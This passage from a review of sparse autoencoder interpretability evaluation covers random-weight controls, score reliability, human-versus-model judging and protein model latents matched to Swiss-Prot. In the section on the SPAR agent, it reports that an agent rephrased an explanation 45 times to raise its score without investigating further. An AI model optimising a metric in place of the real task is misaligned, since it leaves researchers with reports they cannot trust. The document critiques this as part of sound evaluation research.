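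Other researchers mostly disputed the interpretation rather than the result. In an online discussion, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, one commenter pointed out that single-token latents are the easiest to explain, because "fires on this token" is all the scorer needs. Another expected latents from random networks to be much worse than those from trained networks, and blamed the evaluation method for not showing the difference. Heap and colleagues would agree with much of this. They claim only that a high average score doesn't prove that an autoencoder has learned something from the trained model.

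*SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for comparing autoencoders, includes a similar experiment on a Pythia model with a billion parameters. It used detection instead of fuzzing, and the trained model's latents scored only slightly higher than the random model's. Two tests that don't use explanations gave mixed results. The trained model's lead was much clearer in sparse probing, which tests whether a few latents can identify a given property of the text. But the random model did better on a test of whether removing latents disrupts one classifier while sparing others.

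*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a related control that leaves the language model unchanged and fixes part of the autoencoder's weights at random values. These autoencoders scored 0.87 on interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. In a separate test on artificial data with known properties, three of four autoencoder designs accounted for about 71 per cent of the variance but recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the properties.

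Retraining the autoencoder from a different random start and seeing which latents reappear may help tell real latents from artefacts. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), latents from a GPT-2 with random weights could get high detection scores but did not reappear after retraining. However, a latent that reappears in every run can still be given a wrong explanation each time.

### Scores that change with the sample

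Even a score that passes these controls may not be repeatable. Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, scored about 250 latents in each of two models, Pythia-160M and the open 8-billion-parameter model Apertus, while changing one part of the procedure at a time. They measured reliability with the intraclass correlation:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

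The numerator is the variance in scores between latents, and σ²_within is the variance in one latent's score when the researchers repeat the test under different conditions. An ICC near 1 means that each latent keeps roughly the same score, while an ICC near 0 means that the scores can't be used to distinguish one latent from another. The usual minimum for moderate reliability is 0.5. Each cell gives the result for Pythia and then for Apertus.

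| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample of positive examples | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 | −0.01, −0.08 |
| Body of text | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 | 0.12, 0.11 |
| Explainer | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 | 0.48, 0.29 |
| Wording of the explanation | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 | 0.65, 0.85 |

For every score except fuzzing, changing the explainer from Gemini Flash to GPT-4o mini mattered less than drawing another sample from the same text. Low reliability across different bodies of text is partly expected, because a latent for programming terms may be easy to explain on GitHub code but rarely fire on Wikipedia. But van der Ben and colleagues also found poor reliability between two general collections, the Pile and C4, where such specialisation is a less likely cause.

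Pythia's mean detection score stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 on all four bodies of text, which hid changes in the scores of individual latents. For simulation, detection and purity, the ten best latents in one sample overlapped with the ten best in another about as much as two random sets of ten would, which with 250 latents is 0.4 latents on average. A researcher who picks the ten best-explained latents for closer study may therefore be picking latents that scored well by chance.

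In the simulation scores for Pythia, the random sample accounted for 59 per cent of the variance and the autoencoder design for less than 7 per cent. If two papers report different scores for two designs, the difference may come from the text or samples they used.

A low ICC, though, could mean either that the test is noisy or that the latents are all about equally easy to explain, in which case even a little noise would scramble their order. The study also used only one scorer, one layer of each model and two explainers. Fuzzing did badly even when only the wording of the explanation changed, which is surprising because it agreed best with human ratings in Paulo and colleagues' study. The two results are compatible, because that study compared different explanations on particular passages and did not test whether a latent's score would be the same on another sample.

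### Controls to report with a score

The four controls below are cheap compared with the work of interpreting a wrong label, except for the one that requires a second autoencoder.

1. Shuffled explanation. The replacement should come from a similar latent. If the warfarin latent has the explanation "mentions of medicines", swapping it for one about football will lower the score, but so would almost any change of subject. Swapping it for the explanation of a latent about insulin is a harder test, because the score should fall only if the original explanation says something specific to warfarin.
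2. Best explanation-free rule. Researchers should choose the candidate rules in advance and run them on the same items as the scorer. Useful candidates include the position and number of marks, the length of the passage and its place in the file. Chen also proposes copying each negative's pattern of marks from a randomly chosen positive, which would bring any rule based only on marks down to 0.5 on average, but hasn't yet built such a test.
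3. Random-weight model. The second autoencoder needs the same design, settings and training text as the first. Comparing the averages isn't enough, so a report should also give the scores of latents that fire on many different tokens. The same control is possible in other fields, including for protein models.
4. Fresh examples. None of the test examples should have appeared in the explainer's prompt, and at least two independent samples are necessary to calculate an ICC. Activations on new text also need checking against known values. When Chen recomputed Neuronpedia's activations without the special token that marks the start of a text, the typical correlation with the stored values was 0.082. With the token it was 0.978.

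## People and language models compared on the same latents

A model's score for a latent can usefully replace human judgement only if people would judge the latent similarly. Researchers test this by giving people and models the same task on the same latents. In some studies people look for a pattern without an explanation, in others they apply or judge explanations, and in a few they write their own. People and models mostly agree when they judge examples. The results for written explanations conflict, and the largest gap between people and models may be due more to the scorer than to the people.

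### Finding the intruder

In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose of EleutherAI showed each judge five passages and asked which one didn't belong. Four activated the latent and came from the same decile of its activations. The fifth, the intruder, activated other latents but not this one. They marked the active tokens in the first four and about as many random tokens in the intruder. For an imaginary latent that activates on ingredients, a judge might see four recipes with marks on "apples", "lemon", "flour" and "butter", and a football report with a mark on "manager". A judge guessing at random would be right 20 per cent of the time.

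The human judges were the authors. They tested 56 latents from autoencoders trained on four layers of SmolLM2, a small language model with 135 million parameters, and mostly saw 10 to 20 sets of passages per latent. They found the intruder 65 per cent of the time. A third of the latents scored above 80 per cent and one in seven below 30 per cent.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet took the same test, and its scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.85 with the human scores. With 56 latents, the true value is plausibly between about 0.75 and 0.91. The two sets of scores ranked the latents in a similar order, but most latents were more interpretable to people than to the model. Paulo and Belrose call this good news, because it suggests that the models aren't relying on convoluted patterns that people can't see.

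The people had two advantages, though. They had designed the test, so they knew how the intruder's marks were chosen. They also saw each latent many times and could learn its pattern, whereas the model had no memory of earlier sets. Paulo and Belrose shuffled the latents to reduce this effect, but some of it probably remained.

The table shows how closely various automated scores followed the human intruder scores on the same 56 latents. These are Pearson correlations, so the figure for Claude is slightly different.

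| Automated score | Correlation with human score |
|---|---|
| Intruder test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.84 |
| Intruder test, Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.83 |
| Intruder test, QwQ 32B | 0.78 |
| Intruder test, Llama 3.1 70B | 0.77 |
| Intruder test, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.64 |
| Fuzzing (F1) | 0.69 |
| Detection (F1) | 0.50 |
| Similarity of the examples to each other | 0.48 |

The smallest model, Llama 8B, found the intruder only 27 per cent of the time, so using a small model as the judge can make clear latents look uninterpretable. Fuzzing and detection depend on a written explanation, and a bad one can lower the score of a latent that people find easy. This may be why fuzzing and detection scores follow the human scores less closely than most of the models' intruder scores do. Part of the difference between fuzzing and detection may come from the marks, which appear in fuzzing and the intruder test but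 not in detection.

Two people also took the test on a smaller group of 40 latents, with only three to five sets of passages per latent. Their scores correlated at 0.87, and Claude's scores correlated with theirs at 0.86 and 0.69. These correlations are rough because each latent had so few sets. With four sets, for example, a latent's score can only be 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent.

Judges can pass an intruder test without knowing what the latent responds to. A judge who thinks the ingredient latent is about fruit, or food in general, would still pick the football report. The random marks may also make the intruder easier to spot, because they tend to fall on words unrelated to the marked words in the other examples. Latents that fire on a single word are the easiest to test this way, so many of the latents that Heap and colleagues found in random networks, such as the one for "papers",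 would probably score very well.

In another version of the test, all five passages activated the latent, but one came from a different decile of activation strength. If a latent meant the same thing at every strength, a judge could only guess which one. Llama 3.1 70B picked out a passage from the weakest decile among four from the strongest 51 per cent of the time. When the weak passages were in the majority, it did no better than chance. No people took this version. The result fits the finding that explanations written from the strongest examples often fail on weaker ones.

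### Applying and judging explanations

In *C²R*, three annotators recruited at a university followed the whole automated procedure by hand for 30 latents. For each latent, they read passages that activated it, with the active words highlighted, and summarised the pattern in one sentence of at most 30 words. They then used their own sentence to predict which of 15 new passages would activate the latent, making 450 predictions each. A language model wrote its own explanations from the same passages, and GPT-5-mini used them to make the same predictions.

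| | Predictions that matched GPT-5-mini's | Disagreements (calculated) | Correlation between scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 | 97.8% | 10 | 0.74 |
| Annotator 2 | 96.7% | 15 | 0.63 |
| Annotator 3 | 97.6% | 11 | 0.86 |
| Average | 97.3% | 12 | 0.74 |

A match rate of 97.3 per cent is compatible with a correlation of 0.74 because the match rate counts individual predictions, while the correlation compares scores, presumably one for each latent. The autoencoders averaged about 0.92, or roughly 14 correct predictions out of 15. Most latents had nearly the same score, so a single different prediction could move a latent a long way up or down the ranking.

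Suppose GPT-5-mini gets all 15 passages right for 7 latents, 14 right for 16 latents and 13 right for the other 7. An annotator makes the same predictions except on one passage for each of 12 latents where the model scored 14. For six of these, the annotator avoids the model's mistake and scores 15, and for the other six the annotator makes an extra mistake and scores 13. The two agree on 438 of 450 predictions, or 97.3 per cent, but their scores per latent correlate at only 0.73.

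Neither number shows that the predictions were right. If the annotators and GPT-5-mini were each right 92 per cent of the time, each made about 36 mistakes. If those mistakes had been independent, they would have disagreed on about 66 passages. They disagreed on only about 12, so they shared about 30 of their 36 mistakes. Perhaps the examples suggested the same wrong explanation to both, or perhaps the latents failed to fire on text that fitted a reasonable explanation.

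In *From Input to Output*, two annotators rated finished interpretations of 40 latents on how plausibly each one linked what activates the latent to what the latent promotes. For instance, a latent might fire on "cat" and "kitten" and make words such as "cute" and "lovely" more likely. Both annotators were researchers with experience of sparse autoencoders, and neither saw the language model judge's scores. Their ratings had Spearman correlations of 0.81 and 0.78 with the judge's. They agreed with its pass-or-fail decisions on 38 and 37 latents, about as often as they agreed with each other.

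This is a good result for the judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, because the agent that produced the interpretations had revised them using the judge's scores, and those revisions should have exposed a judge that was easy to fool. However, the sample deliberately included latents with low, middling and high scores, which makes a high correlation easier to get than in a random sample where most latents score alike. GPT-5.6 Sol judged a larger set of interpretations, from 250 latents, and agreed with 80.4 per cent of DeepSeek's decisions on the same question. The two samples aren't directly comparable, but the lower figure is a reason not to expect 95 per cent agreement everywhere.

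### Writing explanations

In 2024, EleutherAI compared explanations by one of its researchers, Gonçalo Paulo, with explanations by language models. Paulo explained 35 latents from GPT-2 autoencoders, and the models explained 350. Llama 3 70B then scored the explanations by detection and fuzzing. EleutherAI concluded that the models' explanations were similar to his. Paulo and colleagues later reported that explanations by Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet also scored about as well as a person's.

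The 2024 comparison used only 35 latents, so it could easily have missed a modest difference. In Paulo and colleagues' tests, the middle half of the detection scores ranged from 0.63 to 0.85. If scores varied as much in the 2024 comparison, the average for 35 latents would be uncertain by about 5 percentage points in either direction. The comparison also covered only one person, who had helped develop the scoring methods and knew what kind of explanation scored well. Even so, EleutherAI warned that people don't always write with detection and fuzzing in mind, and that explanations people find good might need a different kind of score.

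*Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) studies autoencoders for vision models. It found that a pipeline built on Google's Gemma did better than survey participants both at writing explanations and at using them to predict activations, although the pipeline worked from captions instead of the images. But this comparison covers only two latents.

The most detailed comparison comes from Parkhamchuk and Payne, who worked in SPAR, a mentored research programme on AI safety. They began by checking explanations that Delphi, EleutherAI's library, had produced for the first 50 latents of a Gemma 2 2B autoencoder. The explainer was Claude Haiku 4.5. An explanation had to meet five criteria:

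- It covers most of the latent's activations.
- It is no longer than one or two short sentences.
- It holds up against edge cases and weaker activations.
- It has a clear scope.
- It mentions any clear effect on the model's output.

Nineteen of the 50 explanations (38 per cent) failed at least one criterion. Parkhamchuk and Payne sorted the failures into four types.

| Type of failure | Number | Example |
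|---|---|---|
| Too broad or too narrow | 7 | A long list of tokens that missed a pattern involving paragraph breaks |
| Effect on output not identified | 7 | An input pattern for a latent that anticipates words related to applications |
| Factually wrong | 2 | "Short substrings" for a latent that fires on tokens ending in "u" |
| Unclear or too long | 3 | 89 words for a pattern that takes 14 to describe |

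The failure rate depends heavily on the criteria. Three of the 19 failed explanations were correct but hard to read, and seven omitted or misread an effect on output, which Delphi does not examine. The other nine, or 18 per cent of the 50 latents, were wrong or badly scoped about what activates the latent, which is all that Delphi is designed to describe. Parkhamchuk and Payne both set and applied the criteria, so other researchers might have counted differently. Because the sample was small, the true failure rate for the whole autoencoder could plausibly be anywhere from 26 to 52 per cent.

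### An agent designed to fix the failures

Parkhamchuk and Payne then built an agent, also using Claude Haiku 4.5, with tools aimed at each type of failure. It could look at weaker activations, read the tokens that a latent promotes, strengthen the latent while the model wrote text, and score its own draft explanations. The most useful tool let it test an explanation on new passages, including ones designed to prove it wrong. For a latent that seemed to respond to the word "video", the agent wrote sentences about music videos. The latent stayed inactive, and the agent worked out that the latent responded to recorded evidence.

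The agent did better on some latents where Delphi had failed. For example, Delphi had explained one latent as the preposition "on", while the agent correctly identified it as nouns related to television. But the agent spent a lot of effort on raising its score. In one run it tested four theories about a latent, then rephrased its explanation 45 times in pursuit of a 2 per cent improvement, without investigating further. It rarely strengthened latents to see their effect on output, because this didn't improve detection or fuzzing scores. Explaining each latent cost between $0.39 and $1.70, thousands of times the price of a single explanation by Llama 70B.

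For the comparison with people, interpretability researchers wrote explanations using Neuronpedia. They could try their own passages and strengthen the latents, and they wrote with the five criteria in mind. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored all three sets of explanations, with these average results for 27 latents:

| | Researchers | Agent | Delphi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 58.0% | 80.9% | 85.1% |
| Fuzzing | 58.9% | 76.5% | 78.8% |
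| Embedding | 85.9% | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| Average of the three | 67.6% | 81.6% | 83.8% |
| Latents on which these explanations scored best | 1 | 13 | 13 |

The study's opening summary gives 58 per cent for the researchers, 82 per cent for the agent and 84 per cent for Delphi, but the researchers' figure is their detection score, while the other two are averages. The researchers' average was 68 per cent.

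The researchers' explanations scored highest on only one of the 27 latents. The sample is small, but chance is unlikely to explain their low scores. Either their explanations were worse, or the scorer couldn't make proper use of them.

### Worse explanations or a confused scorer

One latent fires on phrases such as "so far". Delphi's explanation, "The phrase 'so far'", scored 97.5 per cent on detection. The researchers wrote that the latent fires on "so" or "thus" in "so far" or "thus far", and on "to" in "to date". Their explanation scored 59 per cent.

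The researchers' longer explanation can't be that much worse than Delphi's. It only adds "thus far" and "to date", so any passage that fits Delphi's version also fits the researchers'. Haiku classified nearly every passage correctly with Delphi's version. If it had applied the researchers' version literally, it would have accepted the same positive examples and made extra mistakes only on negatives containing the two added phrases, which are rare in random text. The score should have been close to 97 per cent. Haiku must have misapplied the explanation, perhaps by expecting all of the phrases to appear together or by accepting any passage containing "so" or "to".

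For the latent that anticipates words related to applications, the researchers' explanation described this effect on output and scored 55 per cent on detection, while Delphi's described an input pattern and scored 85.5 per cent. To use the researchers' explanation, the scorer has to judge where the model would predict such a word, which is much harder than recognising a pattern in the text. The low score therefore doesn't show that the researchers were wrong about the effect on output. But Delphi's high score shows that the latent also has an input pattern that a short description can capture, which makes Delphi's explanation the better guide to when the latent fires.

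Parkhamchuk and Payne say that all automated methods produce wrong explanations for latents like this one, which make up about 15 per cent of those they looked at. "Incomplete" would be fairer than "wrong" here, because a description of the input can be accurate even if it leaves out the effect on output.

*From Input to Output* scores descriptions of the input and of the output separately. To score the input description, a model writes passages that should activate the latent and similar ones that shouldn't, and the score depends on how the latent responds to both kinds. To score the output description, a judge compares it with the tokens that become more or less likely when the researchers intervene on the latent. Among latents with two reliable descriptions, a model classified the two as different in meaning for 70.7 per cent. Human annotators often disagreed about this classification,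 so the exact figure is uncertain, but if it is roughly right, many latents need both descriptions.

For a third latent, a researcher's explanation about grammatical words used in nonstandard ways did well in manual tests but scored 30.5 per cent on detection and 26.5 per cent on fuzzing. Scores below 50 per cent might mean that the explanation described the opposite of what activates the latent, or that the scorer rejected nearly everything. If positive examples outnumbered negatives by five to two, as in EleutherAI's 2024 tests, a scorer that always answered "no" would be right 29 per cent of the time.

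The embedding scores, which measure how similar an explanation is to each passage as a whole, also suggest that the gap came from the scorer. The researchers scored less than 2 percentage points below Delphi on them. Their explanations were therefore about the right subject, and the gap appeared only when Haiku had to use them to give yes-or-no answers. This doesn't prove that the details were right, because embedding scores are not very sensitive to detail.

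The automated explanations also had the advantage of being written by the model that scored them, Haiku, and their style may simply have suited it. The agent also had access to scores while it worked, and its explanations became more like Delphi's as Parkhamchuk and Payne revised its instructions. A simple script that tried several strategies and kept the highest-scoring explanation scored higher than both, so a method can evidently improve its scores without investigating the latents more carefully.

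The earlier result from EleutherAI fits this account. A person who knew the scoring methods well wrote explanations that scored about as well as the models' did. The SPAR researchers wrote for readers who wanted edge cases and output effects, and their explanations scored far lower. The two studies used different models, latents and scorers, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that an explanation's style affects its score more than whether a person or a model wrote it.

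Still, the scorer's errors may not explain the whole gap. The "so far" and applications latents, which Parkhamchuk and Payne chose as illustrations, together account for 69 of the roughly 730 percentage points by which Delphi's detection scores exceeded the researchers' in total across the 27 latents. Some of the researchers' other explanations may have been too vague or wrong. The only evidence that their explanations were better overall is that the researchers wrote them to meet the five criteria, which is weaker evidence than an independent test would be.

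Parkhamchuk and Payne also suggest that the latents may limit the scores, since a latent with several meanings has no good one-sentence explanation. They call the evidence for this weak, and the idea does little to explain the researchers' lower scores. If the latents set a ceiling, all three kinds of explanation should score close to it. The agent and Delphi score about the same, but the researchers average 14 to 16 percentage points lower. On the five latents that fire mostly on one token, which should be the easiest to explain, the researchers averaged 70.0 per cent, compared with 89.5 per cent for Delphi.

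Other people could settle the question by applying both sets of explanations to the same passages without knowing who wrote each explanation. If they did as well with the researchers' explanations as with Delphi's, the problem would be with Haiku. The results should be broken down by activation strength, because Parkhamchuk and Payne say that careful human explanations cover the weaker and noisier activations, which make up more than 98 per cent of the total. If that is true, people should do better with the researchers' explanations than with Delphi's on those passages. The work seems manageable, since each annotator in the *C²R* study made 450 predictions.

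### Judges without specialist knowledge

These comparisons used general text, mostly from web pages and other broad collections. The judges were interpretability researchers or, in *C²R*, people with high-school-level English. That choice of judges is reasonable for phrases like "so far", which any fluent reader can recognise. But the agreement between people and models comes from text that both understood.

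In a specialised field, the same tests could measure the judges' knowledge instead of the latent's interpretability. Suppose a latent fires on radiology reports that describe a collapsed lung. If the intruder is a football report, anybody can find it. If it is a report of fluid around the lung, a radiologist would find it, but an interpretability researcher who doesn't know the terms might have to guess. A model with the same gap in its knowledge would also have to guess, and both would get similarly low scores.

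The opposite can happen if the model handles medical text better than the person checking it. The model would find the intruder and the person would not, so their scores would disagree. We can't tell from a correlation of 0.85 on ordinary English which of these situations applies to radiology reports. Finding out would require a radiologist to take the same test.

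## Checking latents against existing expert annotations

In some fields, experts have already labelled the data for their own purposes. Researchers can then compare where a latent is active with where the experts placed their labels. This test needs no written explanation and no language model to score one, so a scorer's ignorance of the field can't distort the result. The best-developed example comes from protein biology.

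### Protein language models and Swiss-Prot

A protein is a chain of amino acids, of which there are 20 common kinds. A protein language model treats each amino acid as a token. During training, it learns to predict hidden amino acids in protein sequences. Meta's ESM-2 models learn enough this way to help predict how a protein folds and what it does.

Swiss-Prot is the manually curated part of UniProt, a public database of proteins. Its curators record which amino acids form a binding site, where the protein interacts with other molecules. They also record which form a domain, a distinct unit of structure or function that can be hundreds of amino acids long. ESM-2 learns from sequences without these labels, so the labels can serve as reference annotations.

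### Matching latents to concepts

Simon and Zou (2024), in *InterPLM*, a preprint that later appeared in *Nature Methods*, compared latents from ESM-2 with Swiss-Prot. They used a small version of the model, with 8 million parameters and six layers of 320 neurons, and trained autoencoders with 10,240 latents on each layer. The comparison had four steps:

1. Scale each latent so that its highest activation across 50,000 Swiss-Prot proteins is 1.
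2. Choose a threshold (0, 0.15, 0.5, 0.6 or 0.8) and count the latent as active wherever it exceeds it.
3. Compare the active amino acids with those that belong to each of 433 Swiss-Prot concepts, and keep the threshold that gives the highest F1.
4. Count a match if F1 is above 0.5 in one half of the proteins and again in the other half.

The second half is necessary because each layer involves about 22 million combinations of latent, concept and threshold, so some could look good by luck. But Simon and Zou split the proteins at random, which can put close relatives in both halves. *From conservation scores to language models* (Bulloni, Vescio and colleagues, 2026) describes a stricter method, grouping proteins by similarity and putting each group entirely in one half. With a random split, a match in both halves is unlikely to be luck, but it may not hold for unfamiliar protein families.

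### Counting recall by domain

Step 3 uses a modified F1 because latents are often much narrower than the annotations. For example, latent 7653 fires on two particular positions in tyrosine recombinase domains, which belong to enzymes that cut and rejoin DNA. It fires on both positions in all 45 of these domains in the test set and nowhere else, so its precision is perfect. But its ordinary recall is only 0.011, because it fires on just two of the roughly 180 amino acids in each domain.

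Simon and Zou therefore count precision by amino acid but recall by domain:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{domains with at least one active amino acid}}{\text{all domains}}$$

This raises the latent's recall from 0.011 to 1.0. The second row of the table shows an imaginary latent that fires on the same 90 amino acids and on another 135 outside these domains.

| Latent | Precision | Ordinary recall | Ordinary F1 | Recall by domain | Adjusted F1 |
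|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7653 | 1.0 | 0.011 | 0.02 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Imaginary latent | 0.4 | 0.011 | 0.02 | 1.0 | 0.57 |

The adjustment is fair for testing whether the latent is related to tyrosine recombinases. An ordinary F1 of 0.02 would wrongly suggest that it isn't. But an adjusted F1 of 1.0 doesn't mean that "tyrosine recombinase domain" is a good explanation. Someone who used it to predict the latent would expect about 180 active amino acids per domain and find two. "Two conserved positions in tyrosine recombinase domains" would be accurate, but Swiss-Prot has no such concept.

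The cutoff of 0.5 is also lenient. If a latent fires at least once in every domain, its adjusted F1 exceeds 0.5 whenever its precision exceeds one third. The imaginary latent therefore counts as a match even though 60 per cent of the amino acids on which it fires are outside those domains.

Counting precision by amino acid can also hide how many unrelated proteins activate a latent. Suppose a latent fires on all 180 amino acids in each of the 45 domains, and on one amino acid in each of 4,000 unrelated proteins. Its precision is 0.67 and its F1 is 0.80, but only about one in 90 of the proteins that activate it contains the domain. A biologist who used this latent to search for new tyrosine recombinases would mostly find other proteins.

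### Latents, neurons and shuffled weights

By this rule, up to 2,548 latents per layer matched a concept, compared with at most 46 neurons. Across all layers, the latents covered 143 concepts and the neurons covered 15. Bulloni and colleagues report 2,309 latents, perhaps from the journal version, but the same 46 neurons and 143 concepts.

Comparing 2,548 latents with 46 neurons exaggerates the difference, because each layer has 32 times as many latents as neurons. The 2,548 latents are about 25 per cent of the total, and the 46 neurons are about 14 per cent. Simon and Zou also trained 20 autoencoders per layer and kept the one that matched the concepts best on part of the data, whereas each layer has only one set of neurons. The number of concepts matched is better evidence for the autoencoders, since extra latents for the same few concepts wouldn't raise it. But 10,240 latents still have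 more chances to match a rare concept than 320 neurons do.

As a control, Simon and Zou shuffled the values within each of ESM-2's weight matrices and bias vectors, then trained new autoencoders on the shuffled model. None of the latents matched a Swiss-Prot concept, but hundreds each responded to one kind of amino acid. Heap and colleagues similarly found that latents in random language models often responded to one word.

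This separation is much clearer than the one Heap and colleagues got from explanation scores, probably because such simple latents score poorly on the Swiss-Prot test. A latent for glycine, a common amino acid, has high recall because it fires at least once in nearly every domain. Its precision is low because most glycines lie outside any particular domain. The control therefore shows that the adjusted rule is strict enough that simple amino-acid detectors fail.

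A match from the trained model can still be a poor label. Three latents in one layer matched the barrel-shaped domain of TonB-dependent receptors, proteins that bacteria use to take in nutrients. Their F1 scores were 0.998, 0.793 and 0.611. Only the highest-scoring latent is specific to these receptors. The other two fire on similar barrels in many proteins, and if they found every receptor, their precision would be about 0.66 and 0.44. "Beta barrel" would describe them better. A person reading the examples can choose that broader term, which a matching procedure can do only if the term is on its list of concepts.

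### Testing what the latents do

Matching a latent to annotations shows only where it fires, so Simon and Zou separately tested how some latents affect the model's output. Glycine recurs at every third position in collagen, and they found three latents that fire on this repeating pattern and three that fire on glycine in general. They gave the model a short sequence with one glycine and a hidden amino acid three positions later, then strengthened the latents only at the visible glycine.

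The latents for the repeating pattern made the model more likely to predict glycine at the hidden position, while the latents for glycine in general changed only the prediction at the visible position. Both groups fire on glycine, so their activations on a single glycine wouldn't distinguish them, but their effects do. Simon and Zou chose this example because success is easy to measure, and they tested only a few short sequences. Checking whether an altered sequence would work is much harder for something like a binding site.

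### Descriptions written by Claude

The annotations covered fewer than 20 per cent of latents across the layers. The 25 per cent above is for the best layer, and may be too high because the procedure counts pairs, so a latent that matches two concepts could count twice. To describe the remaining latents, Simon and Zou used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to explain 1,200 randomly selected latents. They left out latents that too few proteins activated strongly.

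For each latent, Claude received a table of about 40 proteins. The table listed the latent's highest activation in each protein, the positions of the active amino acids, and the protein's Swiss-Prot record, which included its name, family, function, binding sites and full sequence. Claude wrote a description of what activates the latent, then used it to predict the latent's highest activation in each protein of a new set. The median correlation between predicted and actual values was 0.72.

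Claude also had the Swiss-Prot records of the new proteins. One description attributes a latent to the Nudix box, a short sequence found in a family of enzymes, and Claude could apply it by looking for "Nudix" in the records without examining the sequences. The correlation for this latent was 0.98. Testing with the records is a fair way to check whether the description identifies the right proteins, but it doesn't show that the description would help with a newly discovered protein that has no record.

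The correlations also depend on how the researchers chose the proteins. They report that each set contained ten proteins with no activation, ten with activation above 0.9 and two in each of the nine ranges between. The table below gives the correlations that two crude prediction methods would achieve on such a set, calculated from the midpoint of each range.

| Prediction | Correlation |
|---|---|
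| 1 for the ten strongest proteins, 0 for the others | 0.75 |
| 1 for every protein with any activation, 0 for the others | 0.71 |

A scorer that sorted the proteins correctly into two groups but knew nothing about degrees of activation would therefore get about 0.72, the median score. Claude probably made some graded predictions and some mistakes, but the median isn't enough to show that the descriptions capture more than the right group of proteins.

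The test also doesn't measure where in the protein the latent fires. Claude described latent 9047 as firing on enzymes that transfer sugars, at glycine, alanine or proline, usually between positions 280 and 450. The correlation of 0.80 supports the link to these enzymes, but the amino acids and positions could be wrong without affecting the score, because Claude only had to predict one number per protein.

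Simon and Zou don't report results for shuffled descriptions. Swapping the descriptions of two latents for the same enzyme family would have shown whether those descriptions contain more than the family's name.

### Why the two tests hardly agree

Simon and Zou also compared the accuracy of Claude's descriptions with how well the same latents matched Swiss-Prot annotations. The correlation was only 0.11, so one measure accounts for about 1 per cent of the variation in the other. Simon and Zou suggest that Claude can describe many latents well whether or not the annotations cover them.

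If a low match often means that Swiss-Prot has no suitable concept, it gives no reason to expect a bad description. Some latents fit this reading. Latent 9047 matched no Swiss-Prot concept, but its description scored 0.80. The latent specific to TonB-dependent receptors had a nearly perfect match of 0.998, and its description scored 0.73, close to the median.

But the tests also measure different things, since the match depends on which amino acids are active, while the description only has to predict the highest activation in a protein. A latent that fires on part of an enzyme outside the annotated binding site could have a low match and a high description score, because Claude would only need to recognise the enzyme. A latent that fires on a small structural pattern found in many unrelated proteins could be hard to predict from the proteins' records, even if it always fires in the right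 place.

Noise would also weaken the correlation. Each description score depends on about 40 proteins, and van der Ben and colleagues found that scores for language-model latents can vary greatly between samples. Scoring each description on several sets of proteins would show how much of the disagreement is noise. To separate the other two explanations, researchers would have to ask Claude to predict the active positions as well. If the accuracy of those predictions correlated much more strongly with the Swiss-Prot match, the weak correlation would mostly reflect the difference between the tests.

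### When the annotations are incomplete

A latent can also look wrong because the database is missing an annotation. Latent 939 fires on one amino acid in the Nudix box motif. All but one of the proteins that activated it strongly had a Nudix annotation in Swiss-Prot, and the exception had a similar sequence around the active position. Another database, InterPro, confirms that this protein contains the motif, so the comparison had counted a correct activation as a false positive. Simon and Zou found a similar missing annotation for latent 436 and a domain called peptidase S1.

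Missing entries lower precision, sometimes by a lot. If Swiss-Prot recorded only a third of a motif's occurrences, a latent that detected the motif perfectly would have a precision of one third and an F1 of exactly 0.5, so it would fail to match. Coverage of short motifs is especially thin. *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model* reports that curators had entered only about 350 of them in a specialised motif database by 2025.

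Simon and Zou describe selected cases, though, so we can't assume that most false positives are missing entries. To estimate the share that are, a biologist would have to examine a random sample of false positives. Outside reviewers of *InterPLM* also asked why the Nudix protein had no annotation, and whether BLAST, a standard tool for finding similar sequences, would have revealed the motif. If so, the latent was still right, but biologists could already have found the motif easily.

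People still have to interpret latents that match no existing annotation. *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* describes a search for latents that track how well small antibodies withstand heat. Some fired on features known to stabilise these proteins, such as certain chemical bonds, and others fired on amino acids that nobody had linked to stability. The researchers had to work out by hand what the latents might mean, and existing annotations could not confirm that the newly identified amino acids affect stability.

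Board games avoid the problem of missing annotations. Simon and Zou cite tests in which Karvonen and colleagues (2024) compared latents with labelled positions in chess and Othello. A program can work out from the moves whether, for example, a white knight is attacking the black queen, so every position has a correct label. If a latent for that attack fires when there isn't one, the latent is inaccurate or mislabelled. Researchers still have to choose which properties to label, so a latent that matches none of them may respond to something they didn't think of. But the tests are useful for comparing autoencoder designs, because gaps in the labels can't explain why one design does worse. They are less useful for judging whether a language model can explain latents in biology, where the concepts are harder and the labels are incomplete.

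### Larger protein models

*Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders* (Parsan, Yang and Yang, 2025) used Simon and Zou's rule to compare the 3-billion-parameter and 8-million-parameter versions of ESM-2. The autoencoders for both models had 20,480 latents, so the larger model did not have more chances to match an annotation. The ranges in the table cover two autoencoder designs.

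| Kind of concept | Number tested | Matched, 3 billion parameters | Matched, 8 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domains | 256 | 75–76% | 20–28% |
| Regions of interest | 55 | 35–36% | 18–24% |
| Short motifs | 37 | 14–16% | 5–8% |
| All concepts | 476 | 49% | 15–20% |

Model size mattered far more than autoencoder design. Latents from the larger model matched 233 concepts, compared with 72 or 95 for the smaller one.

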